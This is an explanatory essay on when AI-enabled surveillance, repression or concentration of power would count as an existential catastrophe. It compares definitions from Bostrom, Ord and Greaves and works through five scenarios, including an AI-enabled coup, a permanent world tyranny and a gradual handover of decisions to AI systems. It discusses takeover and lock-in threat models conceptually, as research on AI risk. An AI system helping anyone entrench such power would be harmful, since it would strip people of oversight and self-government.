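# When AI-enabled surveillance, repression or concentration of power counts as an existential catastrophe

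## The question, the three tests and five scenarios

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Human extinction is the obvious example, but researchers also count some political outcomes, above all a permanent worldwide tyranny. Artificial intelligence is relevant because it could make surveillance cheaper, repression more effective and power more concentrated. Some of the resulting regimes would be terrible but temporary, like earlier tyrannies, while others might permanently prevent most of what people could have achieved. It is not always easy to tell whether a regime would be temporary or do this permanent damage.

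The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is existential. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population during four years in power. The regime then lost a war and fell. For Cambodians the loss was beyond repair, but humanity's long-run prospects were much the same after the regime as before it. By contrast, a world government that kept everyone fed, safe and entertained but permanently blocked any further change in how people live would kill nobody, yet it might deprive humanity of nearly everything the future could have held. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares cases of this kind to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but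 the long-term damage may be catastrophic.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit helps explain why permanence matters so much. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could continue while the Earth stays habitable, perhaps for another billion years. The difference between a tyranny that lasts a century and an endless one is similar. The comparison is rough because people under an endless tyranny go on living, and their lives may have some value or may be worse than nothing.

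### Bostrom's grid

Most later writers start from a grid that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A risk is endurable if people can recover from the damage or cope with it. It is terminal if it kills people or irreversibly cripples them, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. A risk can therefore be terminal without killing anyone. Bostrom counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people.

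| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

Bostrom marked the boundary with the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. He wrote that it would be extremely horrible but would belong among the endurable global risks because humanity could eventually recover, though it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

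He revised the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He replaced "terminal" with "crushing" and added two levels of scope, trans-generational (harm to many generations) and pan-generational (harm to all or almost all future generations). A risk now had to be both crushing and pan-generational to count as existential. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* gives a reason for the change. Ageing looks global and terminal because it affects and kills every living person, yet the population as a whole does not grow old and die. The revised grid also lists "ephemeral global tyranny", a regime that would rule everyone but not for long, as an example of a non-existential risk.

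A comfortable world regime is hard to place on the revised grid. Bostrom defines "crushing" as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, but a regime that makes everyone rich need not reduce anyone's quality of life. He does mean to include such outcomes, because he counts a future that realises only a small fraction of its possible value as an existential catastrophe. His definition of "crushing" covers them only if one compares people's lives with what they could have been, rather than with what they were before.

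*Calamity Theory*, a book on existential-risk research, criticizes the grid from the opposite side. Its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, calls the bar for "existential" callous and too high to be useful. It objects particularly to Bostrom's remark that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter argues that genocide is more than a local event because its perpetrators try to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. The complaint about tone seems fair, though Bostrom did write that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable or minor. A single category for every atrocity would also hide whether the survivors, or anyone else, can still recover. The chapter's better point is that a genocide destroys something permanently even when most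 of humanity's future survives. A classification should record that loss without calling it the loss of most of the future.

### Severity, reach and permanence

Bostrom's pan-generational scope combines two things that can vary independently in political regimes: how much of the world a regime controls and how long it lasts. The Kim dynasty has held North Korea for more than three-quarters of a century without ruling anyone else, while a global tyranny could be short-lived. Using three tests is clearer.

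- Severity is how much value people lose where the regime rules.
- Reach is how much of the future the regime controls, which may be more or less than its share of the world today.
- Permanence is how likely the regime is never to end. The opposite chance, that it eventually ends and humanity recovers its prospects, is the escape probability.

A simple scale makes the tests easier to combine. Let 100 be the expected value of the future today, which is the probability-weighted average value of all possible futures, and let 0 be the value of immediate painless extinction. Suppose a regime destroys 90 per cent of the value wherever it rules, controls the whole future for as long as it lasts, and has an even chance of lasting forever. The expected loss is then about 100 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 45 points. If the same regime controlled only a third of the future, the loss would be about 15. If it ruled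 everywhere and had only a 5 per cent chance of ending, the loss would be about 85.

Whether 85 points is enough depends on the loss threshold, α, the fraction of the future's expected value that an event must destroy to count as existential. An 85-point loss meets a threshold of 50 per cent but not one of 90 per cent. The multiplication is crude because it assumes a full recovery after the regime ends and ignores the value lost in the meantime, which is small only if the future is very long. Severity can also exceed 100 per cent, because a regime that fills the future with suffering would be worse than extinction.

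Permanence is the hardest test to apply because no one can observe that a regime lasts forever. Researchers instead look for lock-in, a point after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. Much of the argument about lock-in concerns AI that does not yet exist, in particular artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

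### Four possible verdicts

The tests can lead to four verdicts. A serious harm is a grave wrong that leaves humanity's long-run prospects largely intact. A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster, even a worldwide one, after which humanity still has a good chance of regaining most of its prospects. A risk factor is a condition that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss described at the start of this discussion, and an existential risk is the chance of that loss. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that writers often use "existential risk" for both the event and its probability, which makes claims about probability hard to interpret.

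The same scenario can fall into two categories, since a brutal regime in one country may be a serious harm to its own people and a risk factor for everyone else. A condition can also be a risk factor while it harms nobody. For example, 80,000 Hours worries that countries might build strong global institutions to police dangerous technologies and that a totalitarian group might later capture them. How dangerous a risk factor is depends on how much it raises the probability of existential catastrophe, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much to worry.

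### Where the worry came from

Bostrom's 2002 paper included a repressive world government in its list of existential risks. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on the subject, *The totalitarian threat*, for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Caplan wrote that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians. He argued that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. If he is right, a regime that aims only to last could be much milder than Stalin's.

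Caplan asked, in extracts posted earlier on the economics website Econlib (2005), whether the short lives of these regimes were inherent or accidental. If they were inherent, he thought, totalitarianism probably would not count as a global catastrophic risk, but if they were accidental, later dictators might learn to rule indefinitely. The two main dangers he saw were technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government. His subject is now usually called stable totalitarianism, meaning that a state keeps total control of a population for many centuries or forever.

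AI moved to the centre of the discussion a decade later. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He argued that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital records that cover everyone could together shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders, and leave democracies open to takeover from within. In that list, Dafoe called the risk catastrophic but did not claim it would be permanent; he used the phrase "permanent loss in value" only for AI systems that do not share human values. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, says explicitly that robust totalitarianism could be an existential risk if the regime has the potential to be both global (reach)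 and stable (permanence). The entry assumes severity, which is reasonable for a totalitarian state but less so for other kinds of concentrated power.

### What depends on the verdict

On some moral views, whether a scenario counts as an existential catastrophe changes its priority by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom supposes that Earth could support a population of a billion for another billion years, which makes room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He also assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live. On these assumptions, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives, about the death toll Caplan gives for all of twentieth-century totalitarianism. Bostrom's rule of thumb is therefore to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Readers who give less weight to possible future people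 will see a smaller difference in priority.

Funding and careers follow priorities, which depend on probability as well as severity. In a profile from around 2024, 80,000 Hours accepted that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, but ranked it below its top problems because it roughly calculated the chance at under 1 per cent. It knew of nobody working on the problem full time, and guessed that spending on somewhat related work was between $10 million and $100 million.

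The verdict also affects which emergency measures seem justified, so a mistake in either direction is harmful. Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, and that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major one. Caplan drew nearly the opposite lesson on Econlib in 2008, warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. The two positions are compatible in principle but conflict sharply in practice, because the powers that could stop a global disaster include the surveillance and central control that a global tyrant would want. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how to balance the two concerns.

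### The five scenarios

Five imagined cases cover most of the ground.

- Scenario A: A mid-sized state uses AI to watch all of its citizens all of the time, so that no opposition can organise. Other countries remain outside its control.
- Scenario B: A small group uses AI to seize the government of a superpower in a coup. Rival powers survive, with their own armies and their own AI.
- Scenario C: A single regime rules the world and gives everyone wealth and comfort. Nobody outside the ruling group has any political voice.
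- Scenario D: A single regime rules the world harshly and leaves most people in fear. AI systems do its watching, policing and fighting.
- Scenario E: People and institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems until humans have little influence over their own future. No ruler planned this, and there is nobody to overthrow.

Scenario B resembles what 80,000 Hours considers perhaps the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-run future. A totalitarian group takes control of one very powerful country, entrenches itself, and uses the country's influence over major issues such as the rules for space.

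Scenarios C and D both involve a dominant institution, meaning a government or other body with uncontested military and economic superiority. Bostrom described similar scenarios in 2002. In one, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. In another, a few people control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. Scenario C is a case of extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes all the important decisions about the future, whether or not it rules harshly. It is possible that nobody would notice anything had gone wrong. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some dystopias could arrive with little or no bloodshed, and that most people might approve of some of them.

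Scenario E most closely resembles the last of Dafoe's four risks, "value erosion from competition", in which everyone must keep giving up things they care about to keep up with their rivals. There may be no coup, war or decree to mark its start. Convergence Analysis argues that a slow process can still be an existential catastrophe, and Ord dates such catastrophes from the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects.

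## Choosing a definition of permanent loss

Researchers have defined existential catastrophe in four main ways: human extinction, a loss of humanity's potential, a loss of value that one can judge only afterwards, and a loss of expected value that one judges beforehand. An asteroid that kills everyone counts under all four, but a global dictatorship such as scenario D, in which one regime rules the world harshly with the help of AI, counts under only some. Whether such a regime counts depends most on the definition when it has some chance of ending.

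### Extinction only

The simplest definition covers only the extinction of humanity and its descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like it because everyone understands it, but think it leaves too much out. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under this definition, the existential catastrophe was the eruption, not the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover did the worst of the damage, because after it some disaster was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

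In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves (2023) refines the extinction definition before rejecting it as too narrow. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. The biological species also does not matter in itself, since people could evolve into something else, or move from Earth to good homes on other planets, without any loss. Her refined definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, which she calls "humanity" for short. This still excludes a permanent dictatorship whose subjects go on living and having children.

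People also disagree about whether extinction would be so bad. Some philosophers give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think the world would be better without humans because they do so much harm to animals. Greaves notes that these people may still want to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. For simplicity, she assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad and counts other events as existential catastrophes if they are about as bad or worse. The scale on which extinction is 0 and today's expected future is 100 depends on the same assumption.

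### Loss of potential

Most writers define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that an existential risk threatens either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. A global dictatorship can meet this definition in two ways. It can cause what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, by blocking technological change so that humanity never gets near the most advanced technology it could have had. It can also cause a flawed realisation, in which humanity develops that technology but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". This means that people achieve only a small part of the value they could have achieved, and nobody can feasibly put things right later.

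*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One of its examples is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Scenario D fits this example if the regime can never fall.

It is harder to say what happens to humanity's potential if the regime might fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a second regime that rules the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. It would be odd to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent an inescapable regime. But if humanity then escapes and recovers, the loss of potential was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and that Bostrom's definition does not clearly settle such cases.

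Ord's book partly settles them. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes cases in which "there remains some remote chance of recovery", provided that the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little is left. But he leaves the thresholds vague and deliberately does not define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves tries three ways of defining this.

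One option is to define humanity's potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. A technical difficulty is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in theory recreate everyone. Greaves raises a more serious problem with a thought experiment called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Its structure and advanced technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. Because they might escape, the best possible future is almost as good as it was before the takeover, and by this definition humanity has lost hardly any potential. Greaves thinks that a 1 per cent chance of escape is welcome but far too small to stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe,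 so potential cannot mean the best future still possible.

Another reading, which Ord considers, is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about, such as a locked-in global dictatorship, are dangerous because humanity would probably not act well. This reading rules out such scenarios by assuming the best possible conduct.

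Greaves thinks the remaining reading, that potential means expected value, is the right one. She finds it less confusing to drop the word "potential" from the definition and refer to expected value directly.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares outcomes with the most optimistic future humanity could reach, which may be much better than the future one should expect. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000, today's expected value is 100, and a comfortable world regime like the one in scenario C permanently fixes the value at 100. The regime has destroyed 90 per cent of the value of the best possible future, but none of the expected value. Someone who is pessimistic about where the world is heading will therefore count fewer regimes as existential catastrophes on Greaves's definition, which uses expected value, than on Bostrom's.

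### Loss of value, judged afterwards

Greaves also considers a definition based on what actually happens. On this view, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Philosophers call this definition *ex post* ("after the fact").

Under this definition, a global dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it, so a definite answer comes too late to use. In Greaves's case with the narrow escape hatch, where there is a small chance of recovery, the takeover has about a 99 per cent probability of being an existential catastrophe, and an observer living soon afterwards cannot be certain that it is one. This delay matters less than it may seem, because existential risk is a probability, and work that makes such a takeover less likely would still count as reducing it.

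Greaves worries more about events that would count as existential catastrophes but seem not to deserve the label. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across a road. The delay changes whom people meet and which children they have, and a century later one of those children founds a permanent world dictatorship. Under the definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe because it brought about the loss. Since nobody could have foreseen the loss or would have had a reason to prevent the act, Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though not clearly wrong.

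Counting an event as a catastrophe only if the harm is part of the event itself would exclude the central cases too. The deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of that disaster, but most of what humanity loses in a permanent takeover is lost in the centuries that follow, and very little in the week of the coup. The alternative is to count only losses that are reasonably predictable from the event, which is nearly a definition based on expectations.

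### Loss of expected value, judged beforehand

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, a dictatorship that people have only a slight chance of escaping counts from the day it takes over, whether or not they later escape, because most of the probability has already moved from good futures to bad ones.

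Greaves gives a more exact version. An event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to a particular time and a particular person's evidence, if and only if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

In words, the expected value lost through the event C must be more than α times what would be lost through X, the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. V is the value of a whole future, p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports, and E[V, p] is the expected value of the future on those probabilities. The terms p_C and p_X are the probabilities that result from supposing that C or X happens.

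Measuring value against extinction leaves out any value that does not depend on humanity, such as the happiness of distant aliens. It also means that nobody has to decide where the true zero of value lies. On the 0-to-100 scale, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it leaves an expected value below 50 when α is 50 per cent, or below 10 when α is 90 per cent.

Greaves leaves α open, writing that one might set it at 90 per cent but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She thinks this vagueness is desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Ord's requirement that very little potential remain suggests a figure nearer 90 per cent. If "most of the value" means more than half, 50 per cent is enough.

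### A takeover and the discovery that it is permanent

There are two main ways to suppose that an event happens, and the inequality does not specify which to use. Greaves chooses between them with a thought experiment called Secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for the vast majority of people. They organise a resistance movement and hope to overthrow the regime within the lifetimes of people now living. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Everyone else may keep hoping for the rest of their lives, which is reasonable given what they know, but the hope is futile. Greaves then asks whether humanity's discovery of the truth would itself be an existential catastrophe.

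Intuitively, discovering that a dictatorship is an existential catastrophe is not itself a catastrophe, because the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over. But the discovery does count as one if the definition uses conditioning, the standard way of revising probabilities in light of new information. Conditioning on an event means discarding every possibility in which it does not happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

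As an invented example, suppose that before the discovery people have good reason to put the chance of lock-in at 10 per cent, that a locked-in future is worth 5, and that a future in which they overthrow the regime is worth 100. The expected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5. If the discovery would leave no doubt that the regime is locked in, conditioning on it reduces the expected value to 5. That is a loss of about 94 per cent, so the discovery would be an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

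Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means going through the possible worlds one at a time, supposing that the event happens in each, and changing only what the event would cause. Finding evidence of a lock-in does not cause one, so the regime stays permanent in the worlds where it already was. In the worlds where people could have overthrown it, they still can, though they now have misleading evidence that they can't. The chance of lock-in stays at 10 per cent, the expected value stays at 90.5, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. If the news led people to abandon a resistance that would have succeeded, imaging would include that loss, because the news would have caused it.

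The same distinction arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a choice is evidence of a good outcome but does not cause it. People who think only the effects of a choice should matter in that problem have a similar reason to prefer imaging here.

Greaves does not claim that the case is decisive. Calling the discovery a catastrophe might do no practical harm, because plausibly nobody can make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. Still, distinguishing the discovery from the loss is useful for AI-enabled regimes, whose real hold on power may be secret. A leaked document proving that nobody can remove a government would be terrible news, but the loss could only have been prevented before the government became impossible to remove.

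The probability of escape also depends on how the event is described. If we condition on "a dictatorship takes over the world", the probability reflects all the evidence about how long such regimes last. It is zero if we condition on "a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove takes over the world", because that description rules out escape. The takeover in Secret lock-in certainly counts as a permanent loss under the fuller description, but under the shorter one it counts only if the evidence beforehand suggested that escape was unlikely.

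Cotton-Barratt and Ord dealt with the problem differently, by specifying objective probabilities. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, commenters objected that learning about a danger would itself be a catastrophe under the new definition, so people could avoid catastrophes by not looking into them. One of the two replied that they had specified that the probabilities were objective for this reason. Discovering a lock-in does not change the objective chance of recovery, which was already close to nil. When asked what an objective probability was, he conceded that this was a tricky problem and suggested imagining the judgement of an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

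Greaves takes the objective approach seriously. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, and she thinks such a chance is in some sense real even if physics is deterministic. But such chances depend on the level at which one describes the world. A political scientist and a chemist would describe the same regime differently, and it is not obvious whose theory should supply the probability. She therefore leans towards evidential probabilities, which are the ones a person's evidence supports. Bostrom similarly uses the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the available evidence. He compares humanity's position to standing outside a cave that may or may not contain a lion.

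Evidential probabilities also create a problem for catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since. For someone judging in 2023, the takeover is already part of the evidence, so supposing that it happened does not lower the expected value of the future. Greaves therefore asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe when it occurred, using the probabilities from just before it. Anyone judging an existing regime has to do the same, or the regime will seem harmless only because people already know about it.

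### Scenario D in numbers

Scenario D illustrates the definition most clearly. Suppose the future is worth 5 if the regime lasts forever and 100 if humanity escapes and fully recovers, and let p be the probability of escape. The expected value is 100 before the takeover and 5 × (1 − p) + 100 × p after it, so the loss is 95 × (1 − p).

| Escape probability | Expected value left | Loss | Counts at α = 50%? | Counts at α = 90%? |
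|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6 | about 94 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 33.5 | 66.5 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 62 | 38 | No | No |

The regime is equally cruel in all three rows, and only the probability of escape differs. A global tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe if that probability is below about 47 per cent when α = 50 per cent, or below about 5 per cent when α = 90 per cent. The stricter threshold therefore includes only tyrannies that are almost sure to last. People who agree entirely about a regime may still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe because they are using different values of α.

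The calculation understates the loss because it leaves out the harm the regime does before it falls and assumes a full recovery afterwards.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the two inputs. The figure of 5 is a judgement about how bad life under the regime would be, and p has to be estimated from evidence about how repressive regimes end and whether AI changes that.

### Whether permanence is a separate condition

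Greaves's preferred definition also requires the large loss of expected value to be permanent. The inequality alone does not require this, and she uses a third, deliberately unrealistic case to show why one might want to add this requirement.

In the scenario "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people during the twenty-first century, more than the total expected to live from 2200 onwards, and all of them suffer unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal, with humanity's prospects as good as ever. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is still as large as the loss from extinction, so the inequality holds. Greaves suggests that requiring permanence would keep attention on the cases that worry people in practice, in which expected welfare is lower across the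 whole future.

In one sense, every loss is permanent. The victims' suffering will always have happened, so a total of value from the 2020s onwards will always include it. Greaves distinguishes this sense from a test that is applied again at each later date and counts only the value still to come. The sadist's crime is not permanent by that test, because it does not reduce the value from 2200 onwards.

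A strict condition of permanence is compatible with the escape-hatch case if permanence, like the loss itself, is judged by expectations at the time of the takeover. In scenario D with an escape probability of 1 per cent, somebody looking ahead on the day of the takeover would expect every later period to be worth at most about 6 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. The loss is permanent in this sense even though the regime might end.

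For most political regimes the condition therefore adds little, because the factor (1 − p) already reflects how likely the regime is to last. It would matter for a tyranny that caused enormous suffering and then collapsed, which could be as bad as an existential catastrophe without being one. This is a reason to keep the condition, but not to assume that every outcome that fails to meet it is less bad.

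With that condition, Greaves's definition is the most suitable of the four for judging AI-enabled regimes. It covers tyrannies that kill nobody, it takes a chance of escape into account without letting that chance alone rule out a catastrophe, and people can apply it while they still have time to act.

### When the regime unexpectedly falls

If people in scenario D start with a 1 per cent probability of escape but do overthrow the regime and recover, then on the *ex post* definition the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's wording suggests the same view, since he says that one miserable future would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed".

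Cotton-Barratt and Ord would say that an existential catastrophe occurred and that a later event made up for it. They call such a later event an existential eucatastrophe, meaning one that greatly increases expected value. Greaves requires the gain to be at least comparable to the whole expected value of humanity's future at the time. In this example, the escape raises the expected value from about 6 to 100, which easily meets that requirement. Greaves likes this description because it captures both that the takeover was, on the evidence at the time, worth almost any sacrifice to avoid and that it ended up doing far less damage than anyone had reason to expect. It also avoids suggesting that a lucky escape proves the earlier alarm mistaken.

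Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity enters a regime with a slight chance of escape and that chance later disappears, there have been two existential catastrophes. On the numbers used here, this is not always true. If the probability of escape is 1 per cent, the expected value after the takeover is 5.95. Losing the chance of escape reduces it to 5, a loss of only 16 per cent, because most of the remaining value was in life under the regime. Their description is right only if life under the regime is worth much less than the chance of escape.

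With an escape probability of 60 per cent, the order of importance reverses. The takeover lowers the expected value by 38 points, to 62, which does not count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the regime later acquires AI that makes it impossible to remove, the expected value falls from 62 to 5, a loss of 92 per cent, which counts at both. The existential catastrophe would then be the acquisition of that AI, perhaps decades after the coup, and it might happen through a routine purchase of a new policing system.

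### What a threshold leaves out

Any value of α sets a sharp cutoff on losses that vary by degree. At α = 50 per cent, scenario D counts if the probability of escape is 47 per cent but not if it is 48 per cent, although the loss differs by less than one percentage point.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how far people who care about the long-term future should concentrate on existential risk, gives an example in which doing so leads to a bad decision. Terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make life permanently more authoritarian and reduce the value of the whole future by 5 per cent. If a future without either problem is worth 100, refusing the government leaves an expected value of 99 and accepting it leaves 95. Bostrom's rule of thumb is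 to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Following it would still mean accepting the government, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either very good or close to worthless, because the exact threshold would then matter little. Bostrom himself has said the concept is less useful if outcomes vary continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives permanent dictatorship as a reason to think they do, because the result could be anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

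A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that sets out the same argument, thought this overstated the importance of the middle of the range. The commenter suspected that most things that could be locked in, and that lead away from the best outcomes, would leave the world less than 10 per cent as good as it would have been, and so would be existential catastrophes even at the stricter threshold. The commenter offered this as an intuition and allowed for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that does not. If the intuition is correct, the choice between 50 and 90 per cent will rarely matter for a regime that is sure to last. It will still matter for one that might fall, because even a regime worth nothing does not count as an existential catastrophe at the 90 per cent threshold once humanity has a one in ten chance of escape.

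## Judging how bad the outcome is

The severity test compares the value the future would have if a regime lasted with the value people could otherwise expect. A world regime that leaves a future worth 30 instead of 100 has a severity of 70 per cent. The chance that the regime falls is a separate matter, because a cruel regime may be fragile and a mild one very durable. Most people would agree that permanent fear is a terrible outcome, but they disagree much more about permanent comfort under rulers nobody chose.

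### How a future can go wrong without extinction

Bostrom's 2013 paper lists four classes of existential catastrophe: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The classes depend on the idea of technological maturity. As Cremer and Kemp explain in *Democratising Risk* (2024), a chapter criticising the study of existential risk, Bostrom uses this term for a level of technology that gives humanity as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible.

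In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches maturity, while in a flawed realisation it reaches maturity but wastes it. Stagnation could result from a ban on new technology, or from civilisation collapsing permanently or repeatedly. Scenario D, the harsh world regime, is a flawed realisation if its technology is fully developed. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. A free and very advanced civilisation that later fell under a permanent tyranny might be an example. The good centuries before the tyranny would still have happened, but Greaves's definition compares the loss with the value still to come, so even a late tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe.

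Outcomes in the same class can differ in severity. For example, a regime that stopped all research might rule for a million years over a farming world whose people are contented or starving. Scenario C, in which a world regime gives everyone wealth but no political voice, could be stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on how much research the rulers allow.

The EA Forum's entry on dystopia explains that Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An enforced dystopia is one that some inhabitants want and impose on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the best-known fictional case, North Korea is arguably a real one on a local scale, and scenario D would be a global one.

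An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but nobody can escape. The entry gives an example from the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each of them obeys because the others would kill anyone who stopped. Scenario E, in which people gradually hand their decisions to AI systems, could work like this if anyone who stopped would lose out to competitors who carried on.

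In a desired dystopia, most people are content with a world that has lost most of its value. Bostrom imagined a civilisation that hands more and more of its activity to digital minds or AI agents that turn out not to be conscious. It might be richer and cleverer than any society today, and its inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living. But on theories in which wellbeing requires consciousness, none of these inhabitants could benefit.

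Ord's types distinguish dystopias more by why they persist than by how bad they are. Public approval is weak evidence of value when a regime can shape what people want, or when people have never seen an alternative. It is still some evidence, because on many accounts a good life depends partly on whether the person living it likes it. Anyone who calls a popular regime a dystopia therefore needs to say what is missing from it, which can be hard, as Scenario C shows.

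### Wealth without a political voice

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the risk that AI leaves a handful of people in charge of everything, gives several reasons why such a future might turn out all right. AI could create so much wealth that, if the rulers allowed it, most people would live in far better material conditions than the richest people do now. Rulers who were certain to stay in power would no longer need to censor critics or torture dissidents, since autocrats do this partly to protect their position. The rulers might also mean well, for example if they took power reluctantly because rival groups were racing to build unsafe AI.

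These arguments are not especially convincing, according to the profile, and each is weaker than it looks. If AI would also make a free world rich, the wealth in scenario C does not make up for lost freedom, because people could have expected both wealth and freedom. The wealth means only that poverty is not one of the regime's harms. It would count in the regime's favour only if a free world were likely to remain poorer or to share its wealth badly.

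Secure rulers also have less reason to be kind. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now have some self-interested reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Once AI does the work and the fighting, rulers can ignore people's interests whenever these become inconvenient. How they treat people then depends mainly on what they want, and spite or a fanatical ideology could still make them brutal.

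The security that makes a regime milder also makes it harder to remove. Suppose an insecure regime will destroy 90 per cent of the future's value if it lasts, but has an even chance of falling. The expected loss is 45 per cent. A secure regime that will destroy only 60 per cent if it lasts, but has a 1 per cent chance of falling, causes an expected loss of about 59 per cent. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is an expected loss of 50 per cent, only the milder regime counts as one.

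A better argument for scenario C is that a single world regime might prevent other disasters. 80,000 Hours accepts that ending competition could reduce the pressure to neglect AI safety, remove the risk of war between great powers, and make it easier to keep biological weapons away from people who would use them. Suppose that today's expected value of 100 comes from an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 125 and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0. A regime that removed every risk of extinction but made the future a fifth worse would leave the expected value unchanged, at 125 × 0.8 = 100.

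This argument works only if there is no better way to remove the risks. 80,000 Hours thinks that regulation, international cooperation and technical safety work might manage them without a dictatorship. It also warns that the struggle for sole power could make everyone more reckless. Its profile leaves open whether concentrated power would make other AI risks better or worse overall, and if it would make them worse, the regime should get no credit for reducing them.

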